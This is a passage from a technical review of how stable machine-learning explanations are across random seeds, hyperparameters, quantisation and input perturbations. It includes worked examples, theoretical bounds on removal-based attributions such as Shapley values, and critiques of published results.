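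In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) trained pools of 100 networks that differed only in their initial weights, the order of the training data, or the neurons that dropout randomly disabled at each training step. On CIFAR-10, accuracy within a pool had a standard deviation of at most 0.5 percentage points. Yet for up to about 50% of the test images, at least two of the near-best models gave different labels.

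That figure includes every image on which at least one model disagreed with the others, so it rises with the number of models. Two models with 86% accuracy can disagree on at most 28% of inputs, not half, because at least one of them is wrong wherever they disagree.

Apicella and colleagues also compared attributions between pairs of models that gave an input the same label. On tabular data, top-k overlap was generally lowest when the initial weights varied, while changing the data order or dropout had less effect. This contrast was weaker on images. They suggest that chance agreement is more likely on CIFAR-10, where the top 10% contains about 307 values, than in a table, where it contains only a handful. But the expected chance overlap is k/d, or about 10% in both cases, so chance agreement cannot explain the difference. They also warn that low overlap does not prove that two models work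 differently.

### 200 language models that differ only in the seed

Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026) made a stricter comparison in *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*. For each setting, they fine-tuned 200 copies of a pretrained language model, RoBERTa for English or CamemBERT for French. The random seed controlled the order of the training texts, the dropout, and the initial weights of the final classification layer. All copies of a model started from the same pretrained weights, so they probably differed less than models trained from scratch would.

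The researchers kept only models whose accuracy did not differ significantly, and only texts that all of those models labelled the same way. They then scored each token with layer-wise relevance propagation, which gives the same result on every run. To measure agreement, they correlated each model's explanation with the average explanation of the other models, then averaged the correlations.

The first experiment used 10,000 ten-word sentences in two classes, one containing the name "John" and the other "James". It compared explanations of 80 texts across 100 models, all with perfect test accuracy. The correlations between the models' explanations were close to 1, and only the name received a high score. Shuffling the words in the training and test sentences lowered the correlations slightly.

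Loncour and colleagues then replaced "James" with a random word, so that only the absence of "John" identified the second class. For that class, the correlations fell to about 0.7. An attribution scores only the words that are present, so it cannot mark a missing name. The remaining scores were flatter, and correlation does not depend on their overall size, so small differences between unimportant words could have lowered it considerably. The drop is therefore weak evidence that the models reached their predictions in different ways.

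A correlation of 0.7 with an average also overstates how well individual models agree, because averaging 99 explanations removes much of their variation. If every pair of models has the same correlation r, and their scores have equal spread, the correlation with the average of n others is

r√n / √(1 + (n − 1)r)

With n = 99, a value of 0.7 corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.5 between two individual models.

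Agreement also differed between two realistic tasks. The models reached 99.8% accuracy in separating astrophysics abstracts from mathematics abstracts, and about 96% in separating news reports from opinion articles. Loncour and colleagues suggest that the abstracts' distinctive vocabulary accounts for the difference, but note that the texts also differed in length and language.

All the models agreed on the labels of the chosen texts, but their predicted probabilities could still differ. Measuring this difference for each text would show whether the explanations differed most on the texts where the probabilities did.

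### How a hyperparameter grid chose the genes

*Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels*, first posted in December 2025, examines a case in which the explanation is the main result. Biologists train a classifier on gene activity, list the genes with the highest attribution scores, and study those genes further.

The study fitted 10,000 logistic regressions that separate tumours from normal tissue using 1,000 genes. It split the patients into training and test sets in 100 ways and, for each split, fitted one model at each of 100 strengths of a penalty on large weights. C is the inverse of the penalty strength, so a low C means a strong penalty.

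Accuracy averaged 98.4% and differed by only 0.21 percentage points between strongly and weakly penalised models, but their explanations ranked different genes highly. HMGCS2 was in the top 50 for strongly penalised models in 73 of the 100 divisions, but never for weakly penalised ones. CCK was in the top 50 for strongly penalised models in 2 divisions and for weakly penalised ones in 87.

The study then simulated researchers who try several values of C and average the explanations. Each researcher drew ten divisions of the patients and used ten values of C in each, which gave 100 models. The researcher's report listed the top 50 genes of the average explanation. Moving the centre of the grid of C values changed the report:

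| Centre of the grid | C of the single model closest to the report | Share recovered of 11 genes specific to the lowest C | Share recovered of 4 genes specific to high C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 0.0015 | 86% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 0.0071 | 43% | 59% |
| 0.316 | 0.0215 | 27% | 87% |
| 1 | 0.0327 | 19% | 100% |
| 10 | 3.27 | 16% | 100% |

With LIME, the Spearman correlation between the grid's centre and the C of the closest model was 0.92 across 350 simulated researchers. With SHAP, whose values are deterministic for logistic regression, it was 0.89, so LIME's sampling noise cannot be the cause of the correlation.

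The choice of grid would also affect laboratory work. After removing 25 genes that all the models tended to share, the study compared the top ten candidates from a grid centred at 0.01 with the top ten from a grid centred at 10. On average, the two lists shared only 2.4 genes, even though the mean accuracy of the two grids differed by just 0.06 percentage points.

The individual explanations differ because the models differ. For given data and a given C, this kind of logistic regression has a single best set of weights, so a different C produces a different function. Predictions from the two groups of models agreed 98.97% of the time, but the study explained predictions for 200 patients whom another classifier had placed near the boundary between the classes. Agreement over all patients is a poor measure of how closely the models agreed on those 200.

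The averaged report is harder to defend as an explanation of a model because the averaging procedure combines genes from strongly and weakly penalised models. With a grid from 0.01 to 10, the report shared 41 of its 50 genes with the closest single model, and for 43 of 50 researchers it combined the two sets of genes more fully than any model they had fitted.

Correlated genes may explain much of the disagreement, as in the example of the two thermometers. When the study replaced the genes with principal components, which are uncorrelated combinations of them, the explanations formed a single group. This result suggests that correlation caused the disagreement but doesn't prove it, because the replacement also discarded most of the data's directions. The models also differed slightly in accuracy. The strongly penalised ones were more accurate in 96 of the 100 divisions, so a researcher could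 have a small but consistent reason to prefer them.

### Storing the weights at lower precision

Quantisation rounds a model's weights to a limited set of values so that it needs less memory. With b bits, a simple method uses steps of

(largest absolute weight) / (2ᵇ⁻¹ − 1)

If the largest weight is 1, the steps are 0.008 with 8 bits and 0.143 with 4 bits. A weight of 0.30 becomes 0.299 with 8 bits and 0.286 with 4 bits.

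Rabbi, Farabe and Rahman (2026), in *Same Predictions, Different Reasons*, used a more careful rounding method to quantise five image classifiers that distinguished pizza from steak and motorbikes from bicycles. The table shows the average Pearson correlation between explanations of the original and quantised classifiers.

| Network | GradCAM, 8 bits | LIME, 8 bits | LIME, 4 bits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
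| DenseNet161 | 0.977 | 0.987 | 0.984 |
| VGG19 | 0.982 | 0.963 | 0.831 |
| ResNet18 | 0.878 | 0.825 | 0.556 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.811 | 0.384 | 0.284 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.670 | 0.228 | 0.109 |

Rabbi and colleagues conclude that accuracy does not reliably indicate whether explanations stay the same after quantisation. That seems right, but quantisation also changed the outputs. In one photograph of a bicycle, EfficientNet-B0's confidence fell from 0.924 to 0.539 with 8 bits, so its explanation could be expected to change. LIME's sampling noise may also account for part of the low correlations, and repeated runs on the original network would show how much. The noise would have to vary greatly between networks to explain all the correlations in the table, since DenseNet161's was 0.987.

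*Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* (Duan, 2026) applies a similar test to language models. Duan ran the same text through the original and quantised models, then used a fixed sparse autoencoder to correlate each latent's activations between the two. Quantising Gemma-2-2B to 7 bits lowered its perplexity by 5.6%, meaning it predicted text better, yet 18.7% of the active latents had a correlation of 0.9 or lower. With 6 bits, the share was 48.7%.

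Comparing a smaller model, Pythia-70M, with itself gave a correlation of 1, so the procedure adds no variation of its own. However, the share of latents that counted as preserved depended on the cut-off. For Pythia with 6 bits, it was 80% with a cut-off of 0.8 and 44% with a cut-off of 0.95.

Perplexity is an average over many predictions, so improvements on some words can offset losses on others. Duan also compared the logits directly and found an average change of 0.58 with 7 bits and 1.00 with 6 bits. The latents therefore changed alongside the outputs, but perplexity was too coarse to show the output change.

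*Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (2025) counted the neurons with high attribution scores. Reducing precision from 16 bits to 4 raised the count from 966 to 1,104 in Phi-2 but lowered it from 4,111 to 3,765 in Qwen-7B. These totals do not show whether the same neurons remained important.

### When a quantised model explains itself

A language model can also explain its own answer in words. Quantisation then affects both the explanation and the answer, because the same weights produce them.

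In *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?*, Wang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) tested six models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, using three quantisation methods at 4 or 8 bits. The models wrote free-text explanations and counterfactual examples, which are slightly edited inputs meant to change the model's answer. Wang and colleagues scored the free-text explanations by their similarity to human ones and by the errors a grading model found in them. For counterfactuals, they measured how often the answer changed, how fluent the text was, and how much of the input the model had edited.

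On average, quality fell by up to 4.4% and faithfulness by up to 3.9%. In a study with 48 participants, ratings of coherence and trustworthiness fell by up to 8.5%. Some quantised models nevertheless produced better explanations than the originals.

For free-text explanations, the loss in task accuracy across settings was generally weakly or even negatively correlated with the loss in explanation quality, especially for larger models, so task accuracy is a poor predictor of explanation quality after quantisation. If worse answers had caused the worse explanations, the two losses should have increased together. An individual explanation may still change because the answer did, and comparing only questions with unchanged answers would remove that effect. Wang and colleagues think it infeasible to separate quantisation's effect on explanations from its effect on the model's other abilities.

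Some individual scores changed much more than the averages. One faithfulness test adds a hint that biases the model towards an answer, and counts an explanation as unfaithful if it fails to reflect the hint's influence. Another, CC-SHAP, compares the input words that contributed to the answer with those that contributed to the explanation. For one 4-bit version of Qwen2.5-14B, the score on the hint test fell from 90% to 42% on a dataset of sentence pairs, while the CC-SHAP score rose from 0.819 to 0.895. Whether the explanations appear to have become more or less faithful therefore depends on which test is used.

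Quality scores also do not measure explanation change in the sense used for attributions, because two explanations with entirely different reasons can earn the same score.

### A shift that the model cancels

The constant-shift test changes the input and the parameters together so that the output stays exactly the same. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, add a constant m to every input and subtract its effect from the first layer's bias, the constant term added to the weighted inputs:

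w·(x + m) + (b − w·m) = w·x + b

The function f(x) = 2x gives 2 at x = 1, and g(x) = 2x − 6 gives the same output at the shifted input x = 4. The gradient is 2 in both cases, but gradient times input is 2 for f and 8 for g.

Kindermans and colleagues used a network that classified MNIST digits with 98.3% accuracy. They shifted the pixel values from a scale of 0 to 1 to a scale of −1 to 0 and adjusted the biases to compensate. The gradient, Guided Backpropagation and PatternNet, which traces learned input patterns, gave identical maps before and after the shift. Gradient times input, layer-wise relevance propagation and Integrated Gradients with an all-zero baseline input gave different maps. SmoothGrad's maps changed only when those of the method it averaged did.

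Integrated Gradients passed when the baseline was a black image, because the value for black moved with the other pixels. It failed when the shift was a checkered pattern, because the baseline still had one value everywhere, so the differences between the input and the baseline changed by different amounts in different squares.

*Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients* (2022) argues that this comparison is unfair because the black baseline shifts with the input but the zero baseline does not. Shifting the zero baseline by the same amount restores the original explanation, whether the shift is uniform or checkered. In the linear example, a baseline of 0 for f becomes 3 for g, and the attribution is still 2 × (4 − 3) = 2.

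The objection is sound for Integrated Gradients. On the original scale, 0 means black, but on the shifted scale it means white. Keeping the reference point at 0 therefore compares the digit with a white image instead of a black one, so the explanation should change. The test still exposes a risk for users who leave a software default at zero without checking what zero means in their data. The risk is greater for gradient times input, because its reference point of zero is implicit and users cannot change it.

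### Finding out why the explanations differ

A tester can first subtract the baseline variation described earlier. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) found a variance of 0.007 between repeated KernelSHAP runs on one model and 0.145 between models, so noise between runs could account for only a small part of the disagreement between models.

Explanations can also vary with the choice of inputs. *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* checked for this variation after using 20 samples of patients to refit a published method for predicting tumours' resistance to radiation. One model's top-50 gene lists for two separate groups of 40 patients had a Jaccard index of 0.887, while two models' lists for the same 40 patients had an index of 0.108. Most of the disagreement therefore came from the models rather than the patients, although these models were not equally accurate.

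The explanations must also concern the same quantity. Suppose one network gives two classes the logits x and 0, while another gives them −x and −2x. The difference is x in both cases, so the networks always give the same probabilities. But the gradient of the first logit is 1 in one network and −1 in the other. In the gene study, a small minority of neural networks had SHAP values for a logit that pointed the opposite way from the rest. There was no separate group in the LIME results, which explained the probability. Explaining the difference between the logits would remove this ambiguity.

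If the explanations still differ, the next step is to compare the models' outputs on more inputs, including the ones the explainer uses. If LIME or KernelSHAP uses identical samples and settings for two models, the explanations can differ only if the models' outputs differ on some of those samples. For gradients, the tester has to compare the effects of small steps:

(f(x + δ) − f(x)) − (g(x + δ) − g(x))

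Two models can have almost equal outputs but very different slopes, as in the earlier example of the rippled function. If the models' functions agree on every input and the settings match, any remaining difference between their explanations comes from the explanation method, which then violates implementation invariance. A finite set of tests can find a difference between two functions but cannot prove that none exists.

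These extra inputs may be unrealistic. A LIME sample could change one thermometer reading without the other, which never happens in the data. In *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026) argue that explanations should reveal when equally accurate models decide differently, but should not depend on how a model behaves on unrealistic inputs. These two aims conflict for the thermometers, because only an unrealistic input reveals which reading each model uses. An engineer worried that a thermometer might fail would want the explanations to differ, while someone who only wants to know that temperature drives the prediction would not.

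When a model's developer has a reason to deceive, agreement with another model's predictions on ordinary data is an especially weak guarantee that the model's explanations are reliable. Researchers have built models that produce normal outputs on such data but misleading explanations.

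## Mathematical bounds on how far an explanation can move

Many explanation methods, including estimators of Shapley values, fill in missing features with substitute values, so they run the model on inputs that never occur in ordinary data. This makes it possible to build a model to produce misleading explanations. In *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, Lin, Covert and Lee (2023) proved limits on how far such explanations can move when the input or the model changes. The limits depend on how the method fills in the missing values.

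### Three ways to remove a feature

Removing a feature means averaging the model's output over substitute values for it. Lin and colleagues consider three sources of substitutes:

- Baseline removal uses fixed values, such as the averages of the training data.
- Marginal removal takes values from randomly drawn records, whatever the remaining features are.
- Conditional removal takes values that are realistic given the remaining features.

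Suppose two thermometers always agree and both read 20 degrees. Baseline removal might replace the second reading with 0, and marginal removal might replace it with any temperature from the data, but conditional removal replaces it with 20. Only conditional removal avoids combinations of readings that never occur. It is also the hardest to carry out, because few records may match the remaining features. Lin and colleagues trained a separate neural network to generate the substitutes for one dataset, but their theorems assume that the exact distribution is known.

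### From outputs to scores

With d features there are 2ᵈ subsets of features to keep. Let v be the list of the model's outputs for all of them. Each attribution score is a weighted sum of the entries of v, so the whole attribution can be written as Φ = Av, where the table A holds the weights. With two features, the Shapley value of the first is

φ₁ = ½(v₁ − v₀) + ½(v₁₂ − v₂)

Here v₀ is the output with both features removed, v₁ and v₂ are the outputs with only one kept, and v₁₂ is the output with both.

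The absolute values of the four weights add up to 2. The same is true for any number of features, because a Shapley value is always an average of differences between two outputs. If no entry of v changes by more than c, no score can change by more than 2c. An attribution with d scores can therefore move by at most 2√d × c in L2 distance.

The argument also covers leave-one-out scores, which remove one feature at a time, and Banzhaf values, which resemble Shapley values but give every subset the same weight. RISE averages outputs without subtracting any, so its factor is √d. LIME's weights depend on its settings, but Lin and colleagues found that the default settings give almost the same weights as Banzhaf values for 10 to 25 features.

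### When the input changes

To complete the bound, we need a value for c. Let L be the model's Lipschitz constant, so that its output changes by at most L times the distance between two inputs. Baseline and marginal removal fill in the same values before and after the perturbation, so the filled-in inputs are no further apart than x and x'. Therefore c is at most L‖x' − x‖, and

‖Φ(x'; θ) − Φ(x; θ)‖ ≤ 2√d × L × ‖x' − x‖

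With conditional removal, changing the remaining features also changes the values that the method fills in. This adds a term:

‖Φ(x'; θ) − Φ(x; θ)‖ ≤ 2√d × (L + 2BM) × ‖x' − x‖

B is the largest absolute output of the model. M measures how quickly the distribution of substitutes changes with the remaining features, in total variation distance per unit of input change. M is 0 when the features are independent. For two normally distributed features with variance 1 and a positive correlation ρ, the paper's formula gives M = ½√(2ρ/(1 − ρ²)). If L and B are both 1, then L + 2BM is 1 without correlation, 4.1 with a correlation of 0.9 and 11 with a correlation of 0.99.

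The bound can be much larger than the actual change. The linear model f(x) = 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 0.5x₃ + 0.5x₄ has a Lipschitz constant of 1, so an input step of length 0.1 gives a bound of 2√4 × 1 × 0.1 = 0.4. With baseline removal, the Shapley value of feature i is 0.5(xᵢ − bᵢ), so a step of that length in any direction changes the explanation by 0.05.

Lin and colleagues checked the theorem on a logistic regression with four features, two of them correlated. They applied 50 random perturbations of each size to 50 inputs, and every explanation change stayed within the bound. When they multiplied the model's weights by factors from 0.05 to 2, the largest changes scaled in proportion to the factor. Explanations changed most with conditional removal, which is consistent with the extra term.

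When the two features were identical, the bound for conditional removal was infinite, although the measured changes were finite. Lin and colleagues attribute the gap to a loose inequality used to derive the formula for M, but total variation distance would cause it even without that inequality. If both thermometer readings change from 20 to 20.001 degrees, the substitute for a missing reading changes by only 0.001 degrees, but the old and new distributions have no value in common, so their total variation distance is 1, the maximum. A bound based on how far the substitutes move would remain finite.

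Most software estimates the averages from a sample of substitutes, which adds an error that does not shrink as the perturbation gets smaller. For outputs between −1 and 1, the paper's inequality requires about 74,000 samples to guarantee with 95% probability that the estimate for one subset is within 0.01 of the true average. Lin and colleagues used 250 samples for marginal and conditional removal in their tests on real data. The inequality covers the worst case, so the actual error may be much smaller than the bound.

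### When the model changes

If the input stays fixed and the parameters change, the method fills in the same values for both models. When the models' outputs differ by at most c on all the filled-in inputs, their averages also differ by at most c. This gives the second theorem:

‖Φ(x; θ') − Φ(x; θ)‖ ≤ 2√d × max |f(z; θ') − f(z; θ)|

For baseline and marginal removal, the maximum is over every possible input z. For conditional removal, it is over realistic inputs only.

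If two image classifiers use 784 pixels as features and their outputs never differ by more than 0.02, the bound is 2 × √784 × 0.02 = 1.12. This is useless for outputs between 0 and 1 because it would allow a score of 0.79 to move from one pixel to another at the opposite edge of the image. Treating each 4 × 4 patch as one feature reduces d to 49 and the bound to 0.28.

### Removing the √d

The factor √d covers the case where all d scores change by the maximum of 2c at once. Leave-one-out scores all rise by 2c when the output for the full input rises by c and each output with one feature removed falls by c.

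Banzhaf values cannot all change by that much at once. Lin and colleagues also prove that the L2 change in Banzhaf values is at most 2/√(2ᵈ) times the L2 change in v. If none of the 2ᵈ entries of v changes by more than c, the L2 change in v is at most √(2ᵈ) × c. The L2 change in Banzhaf values is therefore at most 2c, regardless of the number of features. For the two image classifiers, this lowers the limit from 1.12 to 0.04.

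Shapley values have a similar limit. The L2 size of a change in the scores is the largest value of Σ aᵢ × (change in φᵢ) over all numbers aᵢ whose squares add up to 1. In this sum, the output for a subset of k features has a weight equal to the mean of the aᵢ inside the subset minus the mean outside it, divided by the number of subsets of that size. For each k from 1 to d − 1, the absolute weights add up to at most √(d/((d − 1)k(d − k))). Adding these limits and the absolute weights for the empty and full subsets gives a total below π for every d. The explanation therefore changes by less than πc, or 0.063 for the two classifiers.

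The harder problem is finding c, because nobody can compare two classifiers on every possible image, and a search gives only a lower limit.

A tester can also use the theorem in reverse. If the exact Shapley values of two models differ by 0.5 at some input, the models' outputs must differ by more than 0.5/π, or about 0.16, on at least one filled-in input.

### Average differences between models

The largest difference between two models may come from a single unusual input, so an average over the data can seem a more natural distance. Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Mutual information-based group explainers with coalition structure for machine learning model explanations*, use the root-mean-square difference in output. They prove that for Shapley values with conditional removal, the root-mean-square change in explanation is no larger than this output difference, with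 no √d or other multiplier. If two classifiers' outputs differ by 0.02 on this measure, their explanations differ by at most 0.02.

A small average difference between two models guarantees little about any one person's explanation. For example, two models that differ by 1 on one input in 2,500 and agree on all the others have a root-mean-square difference of 0.02.

Marginal removal has no such guarantee when features are strongly dependent. Miroshnikov and colleagues give an example with near-duplicate features, to which we add numbers here. Let x₁ and x₂ measure the same quantity, which has a standard deviation of 1, with independent errors of standard deviation 0.01. The models x₁ + x₂ + x₃ and 2x₁ + x₃ have a root-mean-square difference of 0.014. If every feature averages zero, marginal removal gives the attributions (x₁, x₂, x₃) and (2x₁, 0, x₃), which differ by 1.41, or 100 times as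 much. Halving the measurement errors would double that ratio. For some strongly dependent features, Miroshnikov and colleagues prove that no finite multiple of the model change bounds the explanation change.

### Which models should have the same explanation

Conditional removal is less stable than the alternatives when the input changes, but more stable when the model does.

| | Baseline or marginal removal | Conditional removal |
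| --- | --- | --- |
| Multiplier of 2√d × input distance | L | L + 2BM |
| Inputs on which the models' difference counts | All possible inputs | Realistic inputs |
| Explanations are certain to match if the models agree on | All possible inputs | All realistic inputs |

The last row corresponds to two versions of implementation invariance. Lin and colleagues call the original requirement the weak version. It applies to models that agree on every possible input, while the strong version also covers models that agree only on every realistic input. All three kinds of removal satisfy the weak version, but only conditional removal satisfies the strong one.

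To test the difference, Lin and colleagues compared two logistic regressions with weights of (5, 0, 3, 1) and (0, 5, 3, 1). When the first two features were identical, the models always agreed on realistic inputs, and their Shapley values were almost the same with conditional removal but could differ greatly with baseline or marginal removal. As the correlation between these features fell, the models began to disagree on realistic inputs and the gap between the removal methods narrowed.

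Strong invariance can hide which inputs a model uses. If a model returns the first thermometer's reading and ignores the second, conditional removal still gives each reading half the credit, because either one reveals the temperature. An engineer who wants to know which thermometer the model relies on needs baseline or marginal removal.

However, those two methods make deception possible. Suppose two models differ by at most 0.01 on realistic inputs, but only half the filled-in inputs are realistic. If outputs can range from −1 to 1, the models can differ by 2 on the other half, so the average for a subset can differ by up to 0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.005. Lin and colleagues cite earlier attacks that used differences on unrealistic inputs to hide a model's reliance on sensitive features from LIME and SHAP.

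The widely used path-dependent variant of TreeSHAP fails even the weak version. It handles a missing feature by following both branches wherever the tree splits on that feature and weighting each by its share of the training data, so the result depends on the order of the splits. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of two trees that compute the same function, one splitting first on x₂ and the other on x₁. The table shows the scores calculated from this example for a region that contains 27% of the data.

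| Method | Tree that splits on x₂ first | Tree that splits on x₁ first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Path-dependent TreeSHAP | x₁: −0.49, x₂: −0.25 | x₁: −0.29, x₂: −0.45 |
| Shapley values with marginal removal | x₁: −0.40, x₂: −0.35 | x₁: −0.40, x₂: −0.35 |

The feature with the larger effect changes from x₁ to x₂, although the models' outputs are identical everywhere. *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* (2024) gives a similar example in which a feature's score changes from positive to negative. This is clearly a flaw in the explanation method. The interventional variant of TreeSHAP uses marginal removal and avoids the problem.

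### Weight decay and randomised parameters

If a smaller Lipschitz constant limits how much explanations can change, training a smoother model should make its explanations more stable. Lin and colleagues tested this with weight decay, a training penalty on large weights. The product of the norms of a network's weight matrices is an upper bound on its Lipschitz constant, so smaller weights lower that bound.

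The experiments measured how much Shapley values changed under random input perturbations in networks trained with different amounts of weight decay. The data were a table of 4,898 white wines with 11 features each and the image datasets MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Imagenette. More weight decay generally reduced the change, and on the wine data it did so for all three kinds of feature removal. Accuracy hardly changed except on Imagenette, where strong weight decay could reduce it.

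Weight decay can also make a model's outputs less extreme, which would shrink the scores and so the L2 distance between them. This is unlikely to fully account for the results, because Lin and colleagues found similar ones with Pearson and Spearman correlations, which ignore overall scale.

In the cascading parameter randomisation test on the wine data, the correlation between the original and new explanations fell to nearly zero for removal-based methods once the whole network was randomised, but stayed around 0.5 for Integrated Gradients and gradient times input. The image datasets showed a similar contrast. On CIFAR-10, some randomised networks gave every patch the same score, so the correlation was undefined for them.

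Lin and colleagues say their theorem suggests this result, but the theorem sets only an upper limit on how much an explanation can change. An explanation that never changes would satisfy that limit and still fail the randomisation test. The experiment is therefore evidence about these methods but does not confirm the bound. The correlation of 0.5 for Integrated Gradients also differs from the earlier result on Inception, where the signed rank correlation fell to zero almost immediately. The contrast between the two families of methods may not hold for every network and dataset.

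### Why gradient methods need more than a smooth model

The bounds for removal-based methods require only that the model's output changes gradually. A bound for a gradient explanation also requires the gradient to change gradually, which is a much stronger condition. The rippled function has a Lipschitz constant of 2, but its gradient has a constant of 100, and finer ripples would raise that second constant without limit. Sarpong and Commey list Lipschitz stability among the axioms proposed for attribution methods and note that raw gradients fail it in practice.

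Integrated Gradients can fail too, even though it averages gradients over a whole path. Simpson and colleagues cite a proof that it is Lipschitz when the model's gradient is, but may not be otherwise. The function min(x₁, x₂) from the start of this report is an example. With a baseline input of (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives the attribution (1, 0) at the input (1, 1.01) and (0, 1) at the input (1.01, 1), so a step of 0.014 moves all the credit from one feature to the other. The Shapley values are (0.5, 0.5) at both inputs. The function has a Lipschitz constant of 1, so the bound for Shapley values allows them to change by at most 0.04 over this step.

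Simpson and colleagues derive bounds for Integrated Gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad that do not require a smooth gradient, but these bounds are very weak. For SmoothGrad, the explanation change is at most

(2L / m) × ‖x' − x‖

where m is the smallest distance between any two points in the data. The proof first observes that two averages of gradients, each no longer than L, cannot differ by more than 2L. It then divides by m so that the result looks like a Lipschitz bound. If L is 1 and the closest two points are 0.001 apart, the constant is 2,000. Adding more data can only bring the closest points nearer together, which makes the bound weaker.

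The same paper notes that calculating a neural network's exact Lipschitz constant for L2 distance is NP-hard, so an efficient general method probably doesn't exist. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* suggests using networks whose design fixes the Lipschitz constant at 1. Its own bound would then be computable, and users could choose the method's smoothing setting from the bound instead of by experiment.

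Weight decay helps both families of methods. In *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, it lowered the norm of the Hessian and made gradient explanations more stable. Softplus units and a direct penalty on the Hessian also helped, although they barely changed the sizes of the weights. Combining all three worked best.

Sengupta and colleagues give a simpler bound on the explanation change, which is the input change multiplied by two constants. The first constant is for how fast the output changes with the input, and the second is for how fast the explanation changes with the output. They show that a one-dimensional example reaches this bound exactly. But the second constant need not exist for a gradient explanation. In Dombrowski and colleagues' example of a circular level set, the output is the same everywhere on the circle but the gradient is different at every point, so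 no multiple of the output change can limit the explanation change.

### Bounds between the relative stability measures

Agarwal and colleagues derived bounds that connect their three measures of relative stability, which divide the explanation change by the change in the input (RIS), the hidden activations (RRS) or the logits (ROS). For a network with one hidden layer, they state

RIS < L₁ × (‖h(x)‖ / ‖x‖) × RRS

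RRS < L₂ × ‖h(x)‖ × ROS

where h(x) is the list of hidden activations, L₁ is the Lipschitz constant from the input to that layer, and L₂ is the constant from there to the logits. In their test of the first inequality on the Adult income data, the bound was on average 233% higher than the measured RIS, or 3.3 times as high. They call this tight.

The ratio in the first formula is inverted, since the preceding line of the proof leads to ‖x‖ / ‖h(x)‖. Correcting the ratio is not enough, because the proof also confuses feature-by-feature proportions with those of the whole list, as noted earlier.

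A small example violates both versions of the bound. Suppose the hidden layer computes x₁ and x₁ − x₂, so the input (1, 0.999) gives the activations (1, 0.001). Raising x₁ by 0.001 changes the input by 0.1% but doubles the second activation. If the proportional explanation change is N, then RIS is 1,000N and RRS is about N for this pair of inputs. The printed formula limits RIS to 1.14N, and the corrected one limits it to 2.29N.

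The inequalities do hold, with the corrected ratio, if the measures use the whole-list proportions suggested earlier. The hidden activations then cancel when we combine them:

RIS ≤ L₁ × L₂ × ‖x‖ × ROS

Even this version implies only that, if the model is smooth, an explanation that is stable relative to the logits is also stable relative to the input. It does not limit how far an explanation can move, because the change in the explanation appears on both sides.

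## Testing explanations against output changes over many perturbations

To check whether an explanation's scores are right, a tester perturbs the input many times and compares the explanation with the change in the model's output each time. A limit on how far the explanation can move does not show that its scores are right.

Researchers have built two kinds of test on this idea. A prediction test, as we will call it, computes the explanation once, for the original input, and checks whether its scores predict the output changes. A co-movement test computes a new explanation after every perturbation and checks whether the explanation changes most when the output does.

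### Infidelity

Infidelity is a prediction test, which Yeh and colleagues introduced alongside maximum sensitivity. The tester subtracts a random perturbation I from the input and computes

infidelity = average over I of ( I·Φ(x) − (f(x) − f(x − I)) )²

The product I·Φ(x) is the sum of each feature's score times the amount subtracted from that feature. This sum is the attribution's prediction of how much the output will fall, and f(x) − f(x − I) is the actual fall. A perfect attribution has an infidelity of 0.

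The formula treats scores as effects per unit of change, like a gradient. Shapley values are contributions relative to a baseline input b, so a tester has to divide each one by xᵢ − bᵢ first.

The function f(x₁, x₂) = 2x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂ has an output of 4 at the input (1, 1), and the baseline is (0, 0). Setting x₁ to 0 lowers the output by 3, setting x₂ to 0 lowers it by 2, and setting both to 0 lowers it by 4. Each feature changes by 1, so no division is necessary. The table compares five attributions, with all three perturbations used equally often. Its last column gives the correlation between the predicted and actual falls in output.

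| Attribution | Predicted falls (actual: 3, 2, 4) | Infidelity | Correlation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient (3, 2) | 3, 2, 5 | 0.33 | 0.98 |
| Shapley values (2.5, 1.5) | 2.5, 1.5, 4 | 0.17 | 0.993 |
| Lowest possible infidelity (2.67, 1.67) | 2.67, 1.67, 4.33 | 0.11 | 0.990 |
| (2, 1) | 2, 1, 3 | 1.00 | 1 |
| Shapley values doubled (5, 3) | 5, 3, 8 | 7.00 | 0.993 |

No attribution matches all three falls in output. The term x₁x₂ disappears when either feature is removed, so the falls from removing each feature separately add up to 5, but removing both lowers the output by 4. The gradient counts the shared term twice, while Shapley values split it between the two features.

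The attribution with the lowest infidelity is the ordinary least-squares solution, found by setting the derivative of the average squared error with respect to each score to zero. Here the resulting equations are 2φ₁ + φ₂ = 7 and φ₁ + 2φ₂ = 6, so φ₁ is 2.67 and φ₂ is 1.67. Yeh and colleagues show that the general solution averages Integrated Gradients over the perturbations, much as SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of the input.

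The choice of perturbations largely determines which explanation method wins. Yeh and colleagues work out the best attribution for several choices:

- If the tester changes one feature at a time by a tiny amount, the gradient is best.
- If the tester removes one feature at a time, the best method is occlusion, which scores a feature by the fall in output when it is removed.
- If the tester removes random subsets with a particular set of weights, Shapley values are best.
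- If the tester always moves the whole input to the same baseline, every method that satisfies completeness is equally good.

In the example, when features are removed one at a time, the gradient scores a perfect 0 and Shapley values score 0.25. When both features are removed together, the gradient scores 1 and Shapley values score 0. But this second test is very weak, because it requires only that the two features' attributions add up to 4, so (4, 0) and (0, 4) would also pass.

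A claim that one method has lower infidelity than another is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the perturbations used. Removing features in the same way as one of the methods under test gives that method an advantage.

### Correlation instead of squared error

Bhatt and colleagues use a correlation to measure what they call faithfulness. They set a random subset S of the features to baseline values, repeat this for many subsets of the same size, and compute

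faithfulness = correlation over S of ( Σ Φᵢ for i in S, f(x) − f(x with S at the baseline) )

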